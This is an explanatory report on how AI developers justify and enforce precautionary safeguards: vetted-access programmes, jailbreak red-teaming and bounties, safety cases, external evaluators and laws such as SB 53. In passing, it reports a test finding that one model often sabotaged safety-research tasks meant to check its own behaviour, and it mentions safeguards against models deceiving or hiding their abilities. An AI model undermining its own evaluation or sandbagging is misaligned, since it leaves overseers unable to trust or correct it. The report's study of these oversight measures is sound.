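OpenAI has separate programmes for biology and hacking. Members get help with some work that the standard safeguards block, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous requests. Individuals who want Astra's advanced hacking abilities through Daybreak Blue must also turn on stronger account security. This matters because a thief who takes over a vetted account also gets its privileges.

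OpenAI's tests show how much difference the exemptions make:

| Task completed by Astra | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised simulated attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Security workers with standard access therefore lose nearly all of Astra's help with these tasks. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking. Many of those requests presumably fell outside the programme's defensive purpose.

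Vetting also helps with the base-rate problem, because a developer that knows who is asking can allow requests that would look suspicious from a stranger. But it doesn't remove the risk, because the scientists and state-backed groups that Anthropic caught in 2026 might have had qualifications and affiliations that would look respectable on an application. A developer therefore also has to check what approved users do with their access.

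## How can a developer show that the protections are strong enough?

A developer can justify releasing a model by showing that it lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so its case for release had to rest on the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach an inability argument and the second a control argument.

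A developer making a control argument has to specify an attacker and a harm. Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4 concerned people with basic technical training who wanted a biological weapon. The developer then has to estimate how much work an attacker would need to get past the safeguards, how soon the developer would notice and repair a breach, and how much risk remains.

The effort and the repair time have to be judged together. Let *λ* be the number of usable universal jailbreaks that attackers find in a year, and *d* the average time, in years, before the developer closes one. If the discoveries come at random, at least one jailbreak is open for this share of the time:

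1 − e^(−*λd*).

| Jailbreaks found per year | Closed in 3 days | Closed in 14 days | Closed in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 48% |
| 12 | 9% | 37% | 86% |

These inputs are illustrative. The formula overstates the danger from a long project, because the attacker needs a new jailbreak each time the developer closes one. It understates the danger from jailbreaks the developer never hears about, which can stay open for as long as the model is on sale.

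### The seven criteria of ASL-3

Anthropic's policy set seven criteria for the ASL-3 deployment standard. In May 2025, Anthropic matched its measures to each of them.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It had mapped the ways to misuse the model for a catastrophe | Consultations with Deloitte, SecureBio and other experts |
| Defence in depth | Each layer could catch attempts that got past the others | Classifier guards, later review of traffic, a bug bounty, and searches for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets |
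| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, greatly useful help | Attacks by testers during research, before launch and through the bounty |
| Rapid remediation | It would find and fix breaches before they helped attackers much | Research on retraining classifiers against new jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | It had said in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and would review it regularly | Traffic review, the bounty and the forum searches |
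| Trusted users | Other controls made up for weaker safeguards | Vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | The model met the other criteria on partners' systems too | The same classifiers and access rules everywhere, with some differences in monitoring |

Anthropic wrote that it believed these measures met the standard, but it did not claim "total assurance". It published a separate report on whether the measures were sufficient.

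Outsiders will find it hard to assess the evidence on threat modelling. Anthropic sensibly withheld its attack scenarios to avoid encouraging anyone to try them, but this prevents readers from looking for routes the company missed. Anthropic also said it was unsure how long an attacker would need the model, how many potential attackers there were, and whether the route to a weapon would become simpler. Any of these could change the remaining risk considerably.

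For monitoring, Anthropic listed where its evidence would come from, but it named no result, such as a number of successful jailbreaks per month, that would lead it to conclude the safeguards had failed. The list therefore only partly meets the criterion, which requires evidence to be specified in advance.

Anthropic's failure to run its classifiers on its contractor platforms is relevant to the last criterion, although those platforms may not count as third-party environments under the policy. The failure lasted eleven months, so the checks in the table did not lead Anthropic to fix it quickly.

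### A pass mark for red-teaming

Anthropic set no pass mark for the red-teaming criterion. In a footnote, it explained that it had not fixed the number of hours, the testers' level of access or the result that would count as a failure, because a principled pass mark would depend on how well it could monitor use and how quickly it could fix jailbreaks. The formula above supports that reasoning, but nobody could say beforehand which result would have stopped the release.

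A long search that finds no universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it seems. If testers find none in *T* hours, and discoveries come at random, we can be 95% confident that the rate of discovery is below about 3/*T* per hour. Testers in the public reward programme for Claude Fable 5 found none in over 1,000 hours. That is compatible with one jailbreak per 333 hours of work, which ten people working full time would complete in less than a week. This assumes that they are as skilled as the testers, which is a fair assumption for a criminal group but not for a lone novice.

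A developer could still publish a threshold that covers both measures, for instance that experts need at least 1,000 hours to find a universal jailbreak and that the developer fixes each one within a week. Outsiders could then see whether the developer had failed to meet it, even if they disagreed about where it should be set.

According to the same footnote, developers may be unable to pass such tests after releasing a model's weights, because users can probably train the safeguards away. The same applies if untrusted users can retrain the model without supervision. A company that publishes its weights, such as Moonshot AI, therefore probably could not meet this standard for a dangerous model, however good its other safeguards were.

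Testing each layer separately can be misleading too. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. The Frontier Model Forum notes that separate tests help locate a weakness, while combined tests can reveal problems that appear only when the parts work together. It reports that some developers and researchers have begun looking for structured ways to turn such results into estimates of the remaining risk.

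### OpenAI's test and its safety cases

OpenAI does not release a High model until its leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, judges that the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The phrase does not specify how much risk is acceptable. As at Anthropic, the decision therefore depends heavily on the judgment of people who also have a product to launch.

In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its safety rules were out of date and said it was rewriting them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its response included the safety case, which other dangerous industries already use. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, and the claim should name the risks and conditions it covers. A safety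 case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately, and it must state its assumptions, uncertainties and remaining risk.

A safety claim should be specific enough to test and dispute, which "our biology safeguards are robust" is not. A developer could instead claim that a person with a science degree, working alone, needs more than 500 hours to find a universal jailbreak for a given model. A tester can try to disprove that, and a critic can argue that 500 hours is too few.

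OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because it is hard to predict how models will behave at each new level of ability. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its new reviews before internal use and release.

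The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaved. They are therefore more relevant to OpenAI's doubts about Astra during development than to its doubts about ChatGPT agent, which concerned what a novice might do with the finished product. A safety case for ChatGPT agent would need evidence about jailbreaks, account bans and how much help gets past the safeguards.

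### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic moved in a similar direction when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the version in force since July, it asks for a "strong argument" instead of a fixed list of criteria. For known chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that a developer show that neither using nor stealing the model will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will, since attackers adapt. It does promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

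The new standard is closer to what the public cares about because it is based on the remaining danger rather than the number of layers of protection. But it is harder to notice when a developer has left out an argument than when it has left out a criterion.

Anthropic makes the case that its protections are strong enough in its Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report must describe the relevant models' abilities, the protections and how well they work, the remaining risk from each threat, and why the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If that comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

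Each report covers several models as of a single date, so a new model can be on sale for months before the next report appears. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

Anthropic now treats its strongest models as over the threshold for known weapons, so its safety case for that risk depends on the safeguards. It was not very confident that Mythos 5.1 fell below the higher threshold, for new weapons, and it applied strong biological safeguards as a precaution. It had taken the same precaution with Claude Opus 4 at the lower threshold, for known weapons.

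### What the public version leaves out

Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or personal privacy. It has to mark each removal and aims to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees see the full text.

In a full external review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice, and reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, and they can criticise the company freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

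The August 2026 Risk Report shows why outside readers are useful. The public version described AI's acceleration of Anthropic's research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

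The difference matters because Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research partly by a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and crossing that threshold can make an external review mandatory. The case concerned research speed, not weapons, so it is not evidence that Anthropic's biological conclusions are wrong. But it shows that a public summary can be accurate and still convey more confidence than the company has.

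### Who checks from outside

Outsiders have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because it misses the risks of internal use. The paper also argues that testing only the model is too narrow, because some risks depend on procedures that such tests can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every system.

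Government institutes still do much of the testing before release, and the public often learns their results from the developer. In a test included in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, criticises Anthropic for placing this and other declines beneath a reassuring headline. Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because those results depended on private tests, internal tools or very large computing budgets. It found similar problems at OpenAI and Google.

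In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six people from METR, an outside evaluator, what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". They work in Anthropic's offices on its hardware, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

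Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish. As the biology specialist among them, SecureBio is best placed to judge Anthropic's biological safeguards, but it may be able to say less than METR can.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a non-profit research lab). OpenAI lets them publish independently, but it can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

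| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's overall risk | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and records | Two reports; OpenAI may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable |
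| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Saved versions of the model and records from the run | Subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, but nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Researchers who examine models' internal workings | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

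OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but called the terms a retreat from the promise. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

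Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. Its complete findings go to the board's safety committee. But the pilot bans publishing results about internal models, which is a serious limit because precautions increasingly start before release. Under the same terms, an assessor who had found a weakness in Astra's containment in August could have told the board but not the public.

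Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Apollo had already used that right by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a firm conclusion on whether the models could act against users. Such disclosures at least help readers distinguish an inconclusive report from one that found no problems.

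The four OpenAI assessments in the first phase concentrate on training and internal use, and none is mainly about whether an amateur can get help with a weapon. In September, OpenAI had listed its defences against jailbreaks and dangerous help in biology and hacking as one of four areas for outside assessors. The public may therefore learn a good deal from these assessments about the kind of precaution OpenAI took with Astra, but little about the kind it took with ChatGPT agent.

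### Ratings of the frameworks

Other outsiders rate what companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51%.

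| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The last row is the most relevant to whether protections are strong enough. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state how much risk they would accept, then pair each measured level of danger with a measured level of protection. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk. Most used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Companies can improve their governance scores by copying each other, but none of the twelve offers a good model for setting these levels.

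The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also that scoring involves judgment. A company could have excellent classifiers and a vague policy, or the reverse. FAR.AI's comparison of how easily attackers can break each company's defences is better evidence about the safeguards themselves. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's safety cases, both of which might change them.

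### When outsiders find a weakness

No outside reviewer appears to have publicly concluded that a precautionary safeguard was inadequate as a whole. Outsiders have found many specific weaknesses, and developers have usually repaired them and gone ahead with the release. For example, the AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, but OpenAI launched the model after working on those the institute had reported. A jailbreak found within hours might have delayed the launch if there had been a fixed pass mark. Because there wasn't, OpenAI could treat each discovery as a fault to fix rather than as evidence that the safeguards as a whole were too weak.

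The consequences were greater for Fable 5 because the US government imposed them. After the jailbreak in June, it issued a directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Simula reports that Anthropic shut down both models for every user to be sure of complying.

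## What holds a developer to a precaution it chose for itself?

Unlike the order against Fable 5, most of the precautions of 2025 and 2026 began as a developer's own decision, which the developer can usually reverse. Anthropic kept that option open for the ASL-3 measures on Claude Opus 4, in case it concluded that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold.

### Switching the measures off

To use that option under the policy then in force, Anthropic would have had to demonstrate what it could not in May 2025. The obvious first step would have been a larger planning trial, since the uplift in the first one was 2.53, too close to the threshold of 2.8.

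How large the new trial had to be would depend on the result. Suppose it found the same averages, and the margins in the original results describe the spread between participants. With *n* people per group, the top of the 95% interval for the uplift stays below 2.8 if

1.96 × √((0.52² + 0.21²) / *n*) < ln(2.8 / 2.53).

The numbers 0.52 and 0.21 are the groups' spreads divided by their average scores. The condition requires nearly 120 people per group. If the measured uplift were 2.0 instead, about a dozen per group would be enough.

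Even with a good trial result, Anthropic would have had to explain why it didn't matter that Claude Opus 4 had scored above the rule-in line on one of the long virology tasks.

Anthropic has more or less given up the option of releasing its strongest models without ASL-3 protections. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to "maintain or improve" these protections for models over its threshold for known chemical or biological weapons. It can change the details if the measures stay at least as robust. It can still release a model below the threshold without the protections.

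The policy requires classifier guards to be at least as robust as Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. That minimum is low if attackers improve, because a guard as good as the one from 2025 may stop fewer of the jailbreaks in use a year later. If Anthropic weakened a measure it had described in a Risk Report, it would have to disclose any noteworthy change, generally in the next report, so the public might wait up to six months to hear about it.

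### From a promise to a plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. That promise did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3.0 ended the promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

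Anthropic argued that the public cares about the total danger from all developers. If a careful company stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own higher standards, citing RAND's finding that a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. It could have kept the old structure and made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

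Little changed in practice for known weapons, because Anthropic still expects to meet its own recommendation. The change matters most for more capable models, where the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop if it could not meet the standard, while the new one mainly requires it to explain the gap.

In place of some of the old requirements, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic was only moderately confident that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological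 weapons classifiers between April and September.

This is some evidence that a nonbinding goal can lead to useful work. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. It also promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it, but whether it kept that promise is harder for outsiders to check than whether it missed a deadline.

Binding rules have a similar weakness if the company can rewrite them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and, in one area, used tests that were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and replaced the fixed buffer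 with a more general requirement.

Anthropic had sensible reasons for both changes. It had found that the short interval led to rushed tests and that nobody could predict the right size for a buffer. It also deserves credit for reporting breaches that outsiders would probably never have noticed. Still, if a company can relax a requirement after missing it, the requirement limits the company less than its wording suggests.

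Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version, with a record of changes, by the day it takes effect. It revised version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026, and still listed the last of these revisions, version 3.4, as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

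### If a competitor is less careful

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards in the same area. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

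In terms of the earlier decision rule, OpenAI can use the clause only if *m*, the share of the harm that attackers could not cause with other models, has become small. That is a reasonable time to reconsider an expensive safeguard. But OpenAI makes this judgment itself. The final condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than the other developer, also offers little protection if that developer has almost no safeguards, for example because it publishes its weights.

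Anthropic instead starts from its unilateral plan and promises to do more in some situations that depend on competitors. The first two situations apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release if necessary while it keeps a significant lead |
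| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

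The table leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Neither promise to delay applies in that case. The second is especially easy to escape because it applies only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of having good enough safety measures, the chance that all five had them would be only about a third.

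Anthropic can still act more cautiously than the table requires. Its policy says the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and in April 2026 Anthropic added wording to make clear that it is free to do so. But a developer is always free to be more careful, with or without such wording. People write commitments for times when they will be tempted to do otherwise, such as a close race.

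These clauses may soon matter, because on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in an amendment to its share-sale documents, that it had met its threshold for automated research. According to the filing, as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

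The policy allows Anthropic to make such a finding from expectations alone, so this too was a kind of precaution. Proof would have come only after the faster research had already produced models. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July.

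But it is unclear what the finding triggers. The clauses about competitors depend on a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model qualifies. The first situation in the table could still apply if Anthropic expects to develop one imminently and competitors are well behind. In November, Amodei wrote that leading US companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. The news may have appeared first in a share prospectus simply because US securities law makes companies liable for material misstatements in such documents. Investors therefore had a stronger legal claim to an accurate statement about the threshold than the people the policy is meant to protect.

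### Honesty or retreat

The best argument for the new approach is that a promise protects no one if nobody expects the company to keep it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that on balance it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow in practice. An honest policy also shows governments where they need to act. If Anthropic had kept claiming that it could handle every danger alone, legislators would have had less reason to step in.

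GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. This is a serious risk because OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the original policy, adopting broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication, and they might copy a weaker version just as readily.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who developed the original idea with METR in 2023, lists creating "forcing functions" as the first goal. If a company says that training a model without certain protections is unsafe, its staff have a strong reason to finish those protections on time. Anthropic thinks this worked for ASL-3. A recommendation that the company may decline to follow puts much less pressure on an engineer who needs more money or a later launch date.

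The rewritten policy should be judged against what Anthropic would have done under the old one. If Anthropic would have stopped at ASL-4 when competitors did not, it gave up a valuable protection. But it gave up little if it would have weakened the rule at the last moment, and the rewrite gave everyone earlier notice. Anthropic's record offers some evidence for both possibilities. It spent heavily to have ASL-3 ready, but it also narrowed the insider protection eight days before the standard first applied.

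### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of these voluntary policies into law. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows that framework. The law covers risks of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

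The law requires a developer to follow its current framework, but the developer can weaken that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, protection cost $50 million a year, so a company that skipped it would need 50 violations a year, each fined at the maximum, before the fines matched what it saved.

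The law also may not cover Anthropic's RSP, which the company calls voluntary. Anthropic meets legal requirements through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP would not necessarily violate SB 53, though a misleading statement about the risks could still be illegal.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's SB 53 and also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

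Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to more. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. Signatories commit to adopt and implement a safety framework, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. That judgment must include a safety margin for the limits of their evaluations and the possibility that safeguards will fail.

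The EU Code's safety margin is the closest any of the three comes to requiring precaution. Signatories have to leave some room for doubt whatever their frameworks say, though they choose how much, whereas under SB 53 a developer that cannot rule out a danger has to do only what its own framework says about doubt. The EU's penalties are also larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

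Ordinary liability law may also matter. If a company admits it cannot rule out a danger and then releases the model without stronger protection, it gives useful evidence to anyone who later sues it for negligence. Amodei wants this liability to remain even for companies that comply with AI laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own.

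### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. A few days after the release, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that its framework requires for such a model.

The missing safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its real abilities. OpenAI had announced safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring and identity checks, but these don't serve that purpose, because they are aimed at users.

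Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In its view, the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI's tests and Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

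Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI should have followed it or changed it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the autonomy, because an older, less advanced model already had the world's highest scores on tests of independent work.

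OpenAI's position is hard to reconcile with how it treated hacking. It had no definitive test for either High hacking ability or long-range autonomy, yet it assumed the model might have the hacking ability and relied on substitute tests to conclude that it lacked the autonomy. A company can reasonably demand less proof for one danger than for another, but assuming the hacking ability placed a relatively small burden on OpenAI, while assuming autonomy would have required safeguards that it apparently did not have in place.

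OpenAI's own system card called the safeguards associated with High hacking ability "a necessary precaution", which made it hard to argue that they were optional. This weakened a different defence OpenAI could have tried, that treating the model as High as a precaution created no duties because it had never found that the model *was* High.

A cautious label can thus create an obligation the company would not otherwise have. If OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was just below High, which its weak evidence would have allowed, the Midas Project could not have made this complaint. The law may therefore discourage companies from using cautious labels when they are unsure. SB 53 limits this problem a little by banning misleading statements about risk, but a company with ambiguous test results can often choose the lower label honestly.

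One remedy would be for frameworks to specify exactly which safeguards a precautionary label requires. A company could then adopt some of the protections early without inviting the claim that it had to adopt all of them. Anthropic did something like this in 2025 when it announced that its new classifiers initially covered only biological weapons.

The complaint did not lead to any known penalty in the days that followed. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company may choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

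### The missing discussion of Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a complaint that it had failed to publish a discussion of risks for Claude Mythos Preview. The company began using a version of the model internally on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect, and published a system card on 7 April.

Under the current version of the policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. If this rule had applied, the system card would have been 12 days late if Anthropic had made that determination on the first day, and on time if it had made it on or after 8 March.

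Anthropic revised its rules on these analyses in May, so the current wording is only a rough guide to what they required in March. The publication deadline still runs from the company's own finding, which is a weakness because a company that takes longer to reach the finding also gets longer to publish. A deadline that ran from the first day of wide internal use would be easier for outsiders to check.

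### When the government steps in

The US government issued its June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export control law, which restricts what foreigners may receive. The directive did not depend on whether Anthropic had kept its promises. By using export controls, the government could move much faster than a court deciding whether a company had followed its framework.

However, the tool was poorly suited to the danger. It barred foreign nationals, but an American with the same jailbreak would have been just as dangerous. Lawful users in the United States also lost access when Anthropic shut both models down. A rule written for this purpose could have required the company to block the jailbreak by a deadline and suspended only the affected abilities until it did.

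The suspension may also have changed what developers expect. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, sees it as one of the events that made Amodei's September call for slower AI development unsurprising. A company that knows the government can take its best model off the market has a commercial reason to find weaknesses first.

### The promises of November 2026

Anthropic has continued to adopt precautions that no rule requires. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also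 paused the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to improve later ones. The wait gives the company time to study the model first. But Anthropic decides which models meet that description, and it calls the wait experimental.

Version 3.4 of the policy contains neither the wait nor the pause, so Anthropic could drop either without breaking it. Outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay without knowing when training would otherwise have begun. Still, giving up six weeks in a close race is better evidence of sincerity than a promise about the distant future.

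In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes these actions as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. He argues that competition can also push companies to be more careful. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

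Mowshowitz likes this idea but notes that candidates may praise Anthropic's practices mainly to fit in there. He also thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. Recruitment probably works best as an incentive for visible practices that competitors can easily copy. It is a weak reason to keep a leading model off the market for months, because a company that does so may lose customers and the researchers who want to work on the most capable systems.

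Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. Amodei wants a federal law to require risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development, and to let states go further in most areas.

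## How are these decisions explained to the public, and how are they received?

Until Congress passes such a law, the public learns about these precautions mainly from what developers choose to announce. The announcements for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Claude Mythos Preview and Astra differ a good deal in how much they claim and leave unresolved.

| Announcement | Claim about the model | Left uncertain | What users could expect | Left out |
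|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tests | Whether it needed ASL-3 | Occasional blocks on legitimate questions | The attack scenarios that worried Anthropic |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | OpenAI would treat it as High in biology and chemistry | Whether it could help a novice cause severe harm | Extra safeguards, with no detail in the summary | Test results, which were in the full system card |
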